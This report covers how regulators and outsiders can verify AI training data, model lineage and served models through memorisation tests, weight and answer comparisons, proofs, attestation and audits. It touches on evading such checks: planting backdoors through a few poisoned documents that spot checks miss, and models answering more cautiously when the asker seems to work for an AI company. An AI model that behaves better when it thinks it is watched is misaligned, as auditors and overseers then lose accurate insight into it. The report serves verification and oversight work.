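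A match between a model's output and a book has to be long enough to rule out coincidence. Liu and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, disputes that figure because it counts matches as short as five words, whereas researchers normally require about 37. The models also had 100 attempts at each excerpt, working from a detailed summary that could itself give away some of the wording.

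Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real memorisation. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning can make models reproduce memorised text, but not that they could reproduce most of a book. The dispute matters in practice because people planning copyright lawsuits had asked Cooper about using the paper as evidence.

### Planting a marker

Authors can limit the otherwise unknown false-alarm rate by adding a random marker to their text before publishing it. A news site, for example, might add a random nine-digit number to an article. When a new model comes out, the site compares the probability the model assigns to this number with the probabilities it assigns to other nine-digit numbers. If the developer never used the article, the real number is no more likely to rank highly than any other. So if the site counts a rank in the top k of N numbers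 as evidence that the developer used the article, the false-alarm rate is at most k/N. For a rank in the top 1%, the rate is at most 1%.

This calculation requires no knowledge of the training data, because the site itself made the random choice. Zhang and colleagues say the marker must not affect anything else the model might learn from, which rules out a hero's name. A meaningless string hidden in a page's code is suitable, since web crawlers will read it but hardly any people will. They also accept statistical watermarks, which are subtle patterns in word choice that a publisher creates with a secret random key.

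A model may not memorize a marker that appears only a few times in its training data, which makes the marker hard to detect. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) looked for random-looking codes that were already in the training data of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, and could reliably detect those that occurred at least 90 times. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) tested a much smaller model using invented sequences placed in books, and reached an AUC of only 0.75 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) with long sequences repeated many times.

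A large publisher could put the same marker on thousands of pages, but a novelist would have to repeat it many times in one book. Developers also routinely remove duplicate text, which could delete the markers. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes using slightly different copies of a marker, which are harder to filter out. Markers cannot help with books published without them.

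### What lawsuits can reveal

Discovery lets each side in a US lawsuit demand relevant documents and sworn answers from the other. Company records can show that a developer used a book even if the book left no detectable trace in the model. They can also show where the developer got its copy, which no test of the model's weights can show.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a US federal court ruled that training on books did not violate copyright law. According to Ertan and colleagues, the court relied entirely on documents and the company's own admissions to establish that Anthropic had used the books, without any technical analysis of Claude.

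Technical evidence is still relevant to a separate legal question, whether the model itself contains or can produce a copy. Ahmed and colleagues note that in both *Bartz* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judges said the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could output substantial parts of their books. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German court found that both memorised text inside a model and the text it outputs can infringe copyright. That ruling was under appeal in January 2026.

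Lawsuits are slow and expensive, and they require a court that can compel the developer to cooperate. Compelling cooperation may be difficult if the developer is a foreign company with no local office, even if its model weights are available everywhere.

### Which questions can regulators answer?

A regulator can use extraction to find out whether a particular model memorised a particular book, and roughly how easily a user could retrieve it. If the weights are public, the regulator can do this without the developer's help. The regulator should report the length of the matches, the number of attempts and the results for books that the model cannot have seen. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that the number of attempts matters because one exact 50-token match may come with hundreds of outputs that do not match.

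Regulators could also plant markers on web pages that carry a refusal to allow AI training, then test later models for the markers to check whether developers respect the refusal. Dataset inference could support a claim that a developer used a newspaper's archive, if the newspaper has suitable unused articles for comparison. A flag on one document is useful mainly as a reason to ask for the developer's records.

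None of these methods can produce a full list of the training data, because the investigator has to start with a text to look for. They are also poor at proving that a developer did not use something, so they cannot confirm a claim that a model was trained without pirated books or medical records.

Tests also cannot settle whether a developer collected personal data lawfully. Extraction might show that a model can reproduce someone's home address, but the developer could have taken it from a public directory, a stolen database, a customer's conversation or another model's output. The weights do not record the source or whether the person consented. A regulator needs the developer's records to find out, and the legal power to demand them.

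## Can anyone tell where a model came from?

A model's weights show little about where its training text came from, but they can contain strong evidence that it was derived from an earlier model. This evidence can help a company check a supplier's claims, a developer enforce a licence, or a government apply restrictions that extend to derivative models.

Tracing a model's origin means asking whether its developer started from another model's weights, whether the developer trained it on another model's outputs, and whether a service that offers the model is really running it. Outsiders who have two models' weights can often tell almost for certain whether the models are related. An outsider can also check a service for less than a dollar. No comparable test exists for whether a developer used another model's outputs.

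### Comparing two sets of weights

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, small calculating parts that each have their own weights. Developers usually start these weights at random values. The order of the units within a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their connections leaves the model's output unchanged.

If two models started from different random values, similar units will be in the same positions only by chance. If a developer instead trains an existing model further, unit 17 in the new model will usually still resemble unit 17 in the old one. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used this difference to build a family of statistical tests in *Independence Tests for Language Models*.

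The simplest is a permutation test. The tester measures how closely the two models' units match, position by position, then shuffles one model's units at random and measures the match again. After 999 shuffles, the p-value is:

p = (1 + number of shuffles that match at least as well) / (1 + 999)

If the real order ranks above all 999 shuffles, p is 1 in 1,000. For two models with independent random starts, the real order is just as likely as any shuffle to come first, so this would happen in only about 1 in 1,000 tests.

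That does not mean there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the models are unrelated. That chance also depends on how many of the models tested are related, as it does with flags on single documents. A low p-value also doesn't show which model came first, whether both came from a common ancestor, or whether the developer had permission.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 public models that share the design of Meta's Llama 7B, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models was Llemma, which its developers built from Code Llama, itself a further-trained version of Llama 2. The researchers count 750 billion tokens of training between Llama 2 and Llemma. They also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2. To check for false alarms, they trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and the tests found no link.

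A dishonest developer could defeat the simple test by shuffling the hidden units before release. The researchers therefore designed a second test that pairs up the most similar units in two models, regardless of their position. It does this separately for two parts of each layer whose units must be in the same order for the model to work, then checks whether the pairings agree. The test still recognised a derivative of Llama 2 when the researchers replaced any one of 32 large blocks with a newly trained substitute. It has no mathematical guarantee on its false-alarm rate, but it behaved as expected on the 141 pairs of unrelated models.

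Later work suggests that ordinary changes to a model rarely hide its origin. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) uses a lineage score that should be close to 1 when one model is derived from another. In its tests on GPT-2 models, compressed copies averaged 0.999, fine-tuned copies 0.980, and copies with 30–70% of their weights removed 0.937. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) tries to distinguish models that share a base from models that only belong to the same series.

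Some older methods are less reliable. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes an experiment with models that started with different weights but later trained on the same text. Several existing fingerprints mostly detected the similarity of the text, so they could falsely indicate that models trained on the same data share an ancestor.

### Testing a model through its answers

Outsiders cannot compare a model's weights with another model's if the company keeps them closed. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, therefore used only the models' answers. They gave a suspect model and its possible parents thousands of short, random prompts and counted how often each parent produced the same next token as the suspect. They avoided prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would complete the same way.

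Unrelated models sometimes agree, so the researchers also compared the suspect model with a group of control models. They named a parent only if it agreed with the suspect significantly more often than every other candidate and control. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the links they reported were correct, and they found 80–90% of the real ones. The tests covered more than 600 models, none with more than 4 billion weights.

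The results depend heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls chosen at random, the share of correct links fell to 55% in one collection of models and below 10% in a more varied one. Two medical models might agree because both learned medicine, so a tester needs to compare them with other medical models. With more prompts, the researchers found more real derivatives but also falsely linked more models that were merely similar.

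A developer can get firmer evidence that a model was derived from its own by using the order of its training data. Models remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early on, and models derived from them inherit this pattern. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the probability a suspect model assigned to the original's training examples and checked whether it was higher for later examples. If the original developer shuffled its data at random, an independent model would match that order only by chance, so the false-alarm rate is known, unlike in most tests for particular texts in training data.

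The test produced p-values of at most 1 in 100 million for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models. It can work without the suspect model's token probabilities, by estimating them from the model's answers, but it requires knowing the order in which the original model was trained on its data. Few developers publish that order, though a developer could disclose it for Wikipedia articles alone.

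The researchers also found an error in the documentation of a public model, Pythia-2.8b-deduped. According to its name and documentation, its developers trained it on a version of the data with duplicates removed, but the order test strongly suggests that they used the original version.

| Test | What the tester needs | Result | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Both models' weights | Found all 69 related pairs | Worked after 750 billion more tokens |
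| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from the suspect, possible parents and controls | 90–95% of links correct; 80–90% of real links found | Can fail after heavy changes |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | The suspect's answers or token probabilities, and the original's training order | p of 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six models | Worked after 2.3 trillion more tokens, but needed many more queries |

Developers could alter a model's answers to hide its origin, and Nikolić and colleagues did not test this case. *Stemma* (2026) describes a newer method that needs only text from the suspect model, but this method also assumes that nobody is trying to evade it.

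### How Cursor's use of Kimi came to light

In March 2026, the American company behind the Cursor coding tool launched Composer 2 as its own new model, without mentioning that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Within hours, a developer who goes by Fynn discovered the connection. According to VentureBeat, Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program that displayed each request, and one request contained the model's internal name, "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, or training by reward.

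Cursor quickly blocked this way of viewing its requests, as it had done for its previous model. But Lee Robinson, a vice-president at the company, confirmed the connection the same day. Co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that the launch post should have named Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*.

Robinson said the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the computing power that went into Composer 2, and Cursor's own training for the rest. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), published later in March, describes that training as further pretraining followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. Rush names Kimi K2.5 as the base in *A technical report on Composer 2*. Cursor launched Composer 2.5 on 18 May and disclosed in the announcement that the model used the same base, according to Digital Applied (2026).

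Kimi K2.5's licence allows commercial use but adds a condition for large companies. The clause, quoted in *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*, requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 in its user interface. This includes products built on a derivative of the model.

In a statement of 20 March reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting firm Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership". That makes an accusation of theft hard to support, but the statement does not mention the display condition. VentureBeat suggested that Cursor may not have met that condition at first, and Digital Applied still called the question unresolved in May.

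The tests described above might not have revealed that Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Composer 2's weights are private, so outsiders could not compare them with Kimi's. They could have compared the models' answers, but that might not have worked either. Kimi K2.5 has a trillion weights, far more than any model Nikolić and colleagues tested, and Cursor used about three times as much computing power on its own training as went into the base model. If Cursor had used a different internal name, the connection might have stayed secret for much longer.

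### Disputed similarity scores in South Korea and China

Similarity scores can also lead to a false accusation. On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, the chief executive of the South Korean company Sionic AI, claimed that the startup Upstage had derived its model Solar Open 100B from the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air. Upstage was competing in a government programme that required companies to train their models from scratch. Ko's main evidence was a 96.8% similarity between the two models' LayerNorm parameters, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

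LayerNorm parameters rescale the numbers passing through a model. Developers usually start them all at 1 rather than at random values, so they can remain similar across unrelated models. A similarity score of 96.8% is therefore weak evidence that two models share an origin unless the tester also reports the score for models known to be unrelated.

Upstage presented its training records at a public session in Seoul the next day. It acknowledged using some open-source code to help others run the model, and corrected the licence credit, Digital Today reports. The training records settled the dispute, which the similarity score could not do. It ended within days with a public apology and technical verification, according to *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* (Yoo, 2026).

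A Chinese dispute from July 2025 had a less clear outcome. A group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE derived from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. According to zhangxinyue (2025), the group reported a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's code and a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the two models' weights. Huawei said its model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025)).

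*modelDNA* (2026) reports that HonestAGI did provide a baseline, with unrelated pairs scoring roughly 0.3 to 0.7 and derived pairs above 0.9. The score is therefore more suspicious than Upstage's, but the baseline comes from the accusers, and a correlation, unlike a permutation test, has no built-in false-alarm rate. The copyright notice is evidence that Huawei reused some code, but a company can reuse code without reusing weights.

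### Training on another model's outputs

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many prompts, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies commonly distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and some openly distil other companies' models, as the American firm CTGT did with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Weight comparisons cannot detect distillation, because the new model can start from its own random weights. Zhu and colleagues therefore count a distilled model as independent of its teacher. If Composer 2's weights were public, a weight comparison would link it to Kimi, but the same kind of test could not show whether Moonshot had trained Kimi on answers from Claude.

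People often point to phrases that two models share as evidence that one came from the other. But models can pick up the same phrases from the same websites, which now contain plenty of chatbot text. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the predictions of Code Llama and its parent, Llama 2, differed more than those of two unrelated models.

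A model that mistakenly calls itself Claude or ChatGPT provides only weak evidence of where it came from. Its training data may include conversations that someone else posted online, or a public dataset of another model's answers. Even if the name comes from another model's outputs, it does not show who collected them, how many there were or whether the developer broke any terms of use.

### The allegations against six Chinese companies

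On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the joint advisory calls the companies' tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" and says the Chinese government probably knew about them. RANE (2026) reports that the most serious accusations are against DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, with lesser ones against Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

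The agencies allege that the companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to MeriTalk. The advisory acknowledges that distillation is a legitimate research technique (Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*), so the accusation depends on how the companies obtained and used the models' outputs.

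SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies as calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy. The number of distilled tokens neither establishes nor refutes this claim. Ten billion tokens, for example, would be only about 0.03% of the more than 32 trillion in DeepSeek-V4's training data, but a small set of good answers can have a large effect late in training, when a developer teaches a model to reason or use tools.

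The best evidence is probably in the American developers' account records. These can include payment details, network addresses and prompts, which might reveal that many accounts were used to work through the same list of questions. Mahmood's written testimony on distillation cites a memo that OpenAI sent to the House Select Committee on China in February 2026. Outsiders cannot examine the account records, and the companies that hold them compete with the accused developers. Records of heavy use show only that someone collected the outputs. Proving that a developer trained a particular model on those outputs would require the developer's training records or testimony from its staff.

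Before the September advisory, China's embassy in Washington denied earlier accusations of this kind and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar. The quoted statement does not address the evidence about particular accounts.

### Which model is a service running?

A company that pays for a model through an API sees the model's answers and a name that the provider controls. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that a provider might secretly substitute another model to save money. A customer might order the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, for example, and get a compressed copy or the 70-billion-weight version, both of which cost less to run.

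*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checks for this by comparing a service with a trusted copy of the model. The test sends both the same 20 to 25 prompts and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. It needs several answers because a model chooses its words partly at random, so even two answers from the same model will differ.

The tester then measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where they have the same character. The distance between the service and the trusted copy is:

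distance = R + S − 2B

Here R is the average similarity between two answers from the trusted copy, S is the average similarity between two answers from the service, and B is the average similarity between one answer from each. If R and S are both 0.3 and B is 0.2, the distance is 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.2, or 0.2. It would be close to zero if both sources ran the same model with the same settings. To see whether chance could explain the distance, the tester can repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two groups and recalculate it, as in the permutation test for weights.

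In simulations, the test detected compressed and watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4%. It was much worse at detecting a small reduction in numerical precision. It always detected a swap between models from different families, but missed some swaps within the Llama family about a quarter of the time.

The researchers then checked 31 services from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models, in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven services differed significantly from Meta's published weights. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average. Perplexity's services failed every test, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every one. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

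A provider can fail an audit without having swapped the model, for example because it compressed the weights, added a watermark or used a setting incorrectly. But some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

Customers who buy through unofficial resellers appear to face a greater risk. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compares resold models with the developers' official services. The researchers surveyed 17 resellers and tested 24 services from three of them, and 45.8% of those services failed an identity check, according to *AgentProv* (2026). One reseller was passing off GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model, as GPT-5. The failure rate covers only three resellers, so it is not an estimate for the whole market.

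### Partial substitution and gradual change

A tester who has no trusted copy can ask a few revealing questions to help narrow down which model it is. One method, LLMmap, distinguishes 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy using eight questions, according to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026). But *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that such methods can miss a compressed copy of the right model.

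A provider can also send only some requests to a cheaper model, or recognise an auditor's questions and use the advertised model for those. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a test for partial substitution. When a service diverted 30% of its requests to another model, IRIS detected it 85% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. These figures cover only pairs of models different enough for the test to work well.

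IRIS also found differences in 14 of 15 comparisons between providers that offered the same model. The researchers attribute these to compression and to differences in the low-level software that runs the calculations. A sensitive enough test will therefore flag many honest providers. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) notes that answers alone cannot show whether a difference is a harmless engineering choice or a breach of contract. A customer needs to decide in advance which differences matter. For example, it could require the provider to state its compression level, then test against a copy compressed the same way.

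A service that passes an audit may change later. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) separates cases where a provider replaces the model behind a name from cases where it keeps the model but changes its filters, default settings or infrastructure. In either case, the earlier audit may no longer describe the service, and readers cannot tell from the audit alone that it is out of date.

Gao and colleagues' method can detect such changes even in a closed model, because a tester can use the service's own earlier answers as the reference. A regulator could save a few hundred answers on the day it audits a service, then repeat the same prompts every week. If the answers shift significantly, the regulator would know to repeat the safety tests, but would still have to ask the provider what had changed.

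## Can a developer prove its claims without publishing everything?

When a regulator asks a developer which data went into a model, or why a service has changed, the regulator needs a way to check the answer. The developer could publish everything, but that would expose trade secrets and invite lawsuits. It could also offer a technical proof of its answer that reveals little else, or let an auditor examine its records in confidence. Each of these options, including full publication, leaves gaps in what the regulator can check.

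### What full publication does and does not prove

Zingg and colleagues at ETH Zurich compare fully open models with open-source software. A user who distrusts a program can rebuild it from the published source code and check that the result matches the official version bit for bit. Nobody can do this with a large language model, because retraining costs too much and would produce different weights even from the same data and code.

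The difference comes from rounding. Computers round almost every sum, so the order of addition matters. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. It would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would still give 1,000. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. Training chips split each sum into many parts and combine them in an order that varies with the hardware. Over a long training run, these tiny differences lead to different weights.

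A dishonest developer could publish a clean dataset, secretly add poisoned documents during training, and release the resulting weights. Outsiders who retrained the model and got different weights would not know whether the difference came from poisoned data or rounding errors.

Openness still allows many useful checks. Users can search the data for benchmark questions, review the code for malicious instructions, and retrain part of the model to see whether the results are roughly right. Regulators can check whether the developer's code filters out hazardous material. If a dataset is faulty, investigators can find out who was responsible for it.

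Outsiders can sometimes refute a claim about training data even when they cannot confirm one, as Kuditipudi and colleagues did when they found the error in Pythia's documentation. Zingg and colleagues may therefore be too pessimistic in doubting that openness deters a dishonest developer if outsiders are unlikely to catch the deception. But the Pythia error involved a whole dataset, and the test would probably have missed a few hundred extra documents.

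Publishing the data also has drawbacks. An attacker can search it for languages in which the model had little safety training, then write harmful requests in those languages. Copyright holders can easily prove that the developer used their work, and some developers now withhold part of their data. Zingg and colleagues don't recommend a particular level of openness, but they point out that a closed developer could get some of the same benefits by letting a government audit its model under a confidentiality agreement.

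### A training run that anyone can repeat

In September 2026, the company Gensyn released a small model whose training avoids the rounding problem. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open-1B* how they made every chip add numbers in the same order, round in the same way and draw the same random numbers. An auditor can then check a single training step on one machine:

1. Load a published checkpoint, and use the run's published settings to reconstruct the exact text that the cluster processed next.
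2. Work through the share of each of the cluster's 48 chips in turn, adding the results in the order that the cluster used.
3. Update the weights and calculate their hash.
4. Compare this hash with the one Gensyn published for that step. They should be identical.

Gensyn trained Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens. Training took 27.8 days on 48 Nvidia H100 chips. Repeating all 80,957 steps on one H100 would take more than three and a half years at the same speed, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to each check a few steps.

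Making the training run repeatable slowed it to about a fifth of its normal speed. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks where the similar-sized OLMo 2 1B scored 31.9, though OLMo 2 1B was trained on ten times as much text. DeepSeek-V4 has about 1,000 times as many weights as Open-1B. Auditors also have to rely on a proprietary Gensyn library for the calculations.

A complete audit would prove that the published data produced the weights and rule out secret additions, but it would not show that the data are harmless. It also requires the developer to publish everything, so a developer that wants to keep its data or weights private needs another kind of proof.

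### Hashes and spot checks

The simplest private proof is a hash of the training data, which a developer can publish before training without releasing the data. If a court later obtains the dataset, it can recalculate the hash and see whether the developer has altered the data. Hashing takes few resources, but a matching hash does not show that the developer trained the model on that dataset.

Zingg and colleagues suggest that the developer could also use a public source of random numbers to choose which documents to train on and in what order. That would make it harder to place poisoned documents where they would have the most effect. Nobody yet knows how well this would work, and users would still have to trust that the developer trained on the selected documents.

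To check the training itself, someone has to recalculate at least part of it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for a customer who pays a company to fine-tune a model whose weights the customer cannot see.

1. The company publishes a hash of the original model. The customer supplies the training examples and settings.
2. During training, the company divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few training steps. It saves the numbers at the edges of each block and sends their hashes to the customer.
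3. After training, the customer picks some blocks to check.
4. Secure hardware at the company recalculates those blocks. The customer learns only whether the saved numbers match their hashes and whether the results agree, apart from small rounding differences.

In tests on Qwen3-14B, recording this evidence made fine-tuning take 11–28% longer. The evidence took up 179–304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples, so a job with 100,000 examples might need 9 to 15 terabytes. Recalculating one block took 30 seconds to two minutes.

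Random checks work well against widespread cheating. If 5% of the segments of a training run are false, 60 random checks will catch at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If only one segment in 1,000 is false, 60 checks will catch one about 6% of the time, and reaching 95% would take about 3,000 checks.

A dishonest developer who knows that random checks can miss small changes will tamper with as few training segments as possible. A few poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. In a training run as long as Open-1B's, 60 random checks would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a single altered step.

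Jin and colleagues reply that customers can choose which parts of the training to check. A customer worried about poisoned data can check only the first block of each training step, where the examples enter the model. But this works because the customer supplied the examples and knows what they should be. An outsider checking DeepSeek's training would first need DeepSeek to hand over its data.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

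A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a calculation gave a particular result without revealing the private numbers behind it. The developer first publishes a commitment to those numbers, which, like a hash, hides them but prevents the developer from changing them later. The developer then turns the calculation into a large set of equations and produces a proof that the committed numbers satisfy them. The auditor tests the equations at a few random points, where a false calculation would almost certainly fail.

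Checking a proof can take less than a second, but producing one is slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one earlier system needed 882 seconds for each training step of an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. At that rate, proving as many steps as Open-1B's run contained would take more than two years, even for a network about 160 times smaller than Open-1B. Proving is faster when fine-tuning changes only a small set of added weights, for which *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17–31 seconds per step.

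Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove each training step by proving only the finished model's score on a test. The auditor first decides how to measure performance, and the developer then commits to the model's weights. The auditor reveals the test questions only after that commitment, so the developer cannot adjust the model to fit them. The developer returns a score and a proof that the committed weights produced it.

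The researchers estimate that a complete proof would take 131 seconds for a 13-billion-weight model reading 512 tokens. They got this figure by adding up the times for separate parts of the calculation, which they ran on artificial numbers.

A regulator could use this method to run a private test like CAISI's PortBench on a closed model. The regulator could use each set of questions only once, because the developer sees them. It would also need evidence that the developer's public service runs the committed weights. Proving that for every answer is still impractical. Jin and colleagues cite a system that needed up to 15 minutes to generate a proof for one token from a 13-billion-weight model.

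### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware is much faster, but the auditor has to trust the company that made the chip. Some chips can run a program in protected memory that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. When a training program starts there, the chip calculates the program's hash and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The program can add the hashes of the data it used and the weights it produced. Anyone who has the same files can check this signed record, which is called an attestation.

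The public can fully check an attestation only if the developer has published those files, as Zingg and colleagues point out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests narrower claims that a developer might prove to a regulator while keeping its model secret. For example, the developer could show that it ran a particular safety test and got a particular result, or that it did not use a prohibited dataset.

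The protection barely slows a model when it answers questions. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7% for a model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. Training is harder to protect because it needs many chips working together. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that the secure mode of AI chips did not yet support work spread across several chips. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* described a system that also encrypts the links between chips. But leading models train on hundreds or thousands of chips, and Zingg and colleagues wrote in October that attested training had worked only for small models and fine-tuning.

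| Method | What it can show | Largest demonstration | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the data | The developer has not changed the data since publishing the hash | Works at any size | Does not show that the developer used the data |
| Repeatable training | The published data produced the weights | Pretraining of a 1.61-billion-weight model | About five times slower; requires full publication |
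| Spot checks | The checked segments are correct | Fine-tuning of a 14-billion-weight model | Can miss rare tampering |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Each step followed the stated method | A 10-million-weight network; light fine-tuning of language models | Very slow |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a score | The committed weights earned the score | Estimated for 13 billion weights | Shows nothing about training |
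| Attested training | A known program turned known data into the weights | Small models and fine-tuning | Depends on the chipmaker and the chip's security |

### Audits under confidentiality

Even a perfect record of how a developer trained a model would not reveal a skipped safety test, a warning that managers ignored or a riskier model that only staff use. Auditors need access to internal documents and employees to find these.

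Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At higher levels, auditors get more access and rely less on what the company tells them.

| Level | Access | Time and estimated cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on and off; some internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between written policy and practice; hidden training runs |
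| 2. Moderate | Some of the model's internals; samples of training data and logs; staff interviews | Months; $1 million or more | Long-running concealment; problems in areas the auditor did not sample |
| 3. High | All models and training data; authority to examine any decision | Several years; several million dollars a year | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware attestation and surprise inspections | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

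The cost estimates are very uncertain. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for leading developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered only level 1 achievable. They expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026 and thought level 4 might be possible by late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

Query access alone is not enough to verify a developer's claims because it shows only how one version of a model behaves during the test. The developer may use a less restricted version internally, or loosen a filter a week later. It may have run many safety tests and published only the most flattering results. It may protect its public service well but guard the model's weights poorly, so a thief could steal them and run the model without filters.

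A model's answers can also depend on who seems to be asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August experiment by the non-profit lab Transluce. Leading models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company, though the effect was small on average. Auditors who cannot disguise their queries may therefore see better behaviour than ordinary users do.

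Anyone can study the weights of open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, access that a closed developer would give auditors only at level 3. But outsiders cannot read DeepSeek's internal test results or interview its staff, so in those respects they know less than a level 1 auditor would.

Documents alone may not help much either. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them nothing. He said auditors "need access to people, primarily".

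A company can protect its secrets during an audit. Auditors can work on its premises or on computers it monitors. The auditors can publish a summary and give the full report to the company's board or a regulator. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried software that uses secure chips to protect both the model and the evaluator's tests, but so far only on small systems outside commercial use.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

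Evaluators usually depend on AI companies for access and sometimes for money. Companies can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether the results become public. An evaluator that needs the next contract has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients.

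They recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited, and that someone other than the audited company pay for audits from level 3 upwards. They also want a supervisory body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the US body that oversees company accountants.

Brundage runs AVERI, an institute that promotes AI audits, so he has an interest in their growth. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million, including donations from the AI Underwriting Company and from employees of leading AI companies. Insurers could also create pressure for audits by offering better terms to businesses that use audited models.

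### What companies had tried by December 2026

Brundage and colleagues count the non-profit METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first level 1 audits. Outside experts also reviewed OpenAI's safety work on its open-weight gpt-oss models, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's systems. Most of these were single assessments, so they could become outdated if the models changed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found that some companies' safety frameworks lacked independent audits.

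On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have about as much access as its own risk teams and could publish their findings. The company could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that decisions about what to remove would be political and commercial. She also called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture", in which auditors come to identify with the people they are meant to criticise.

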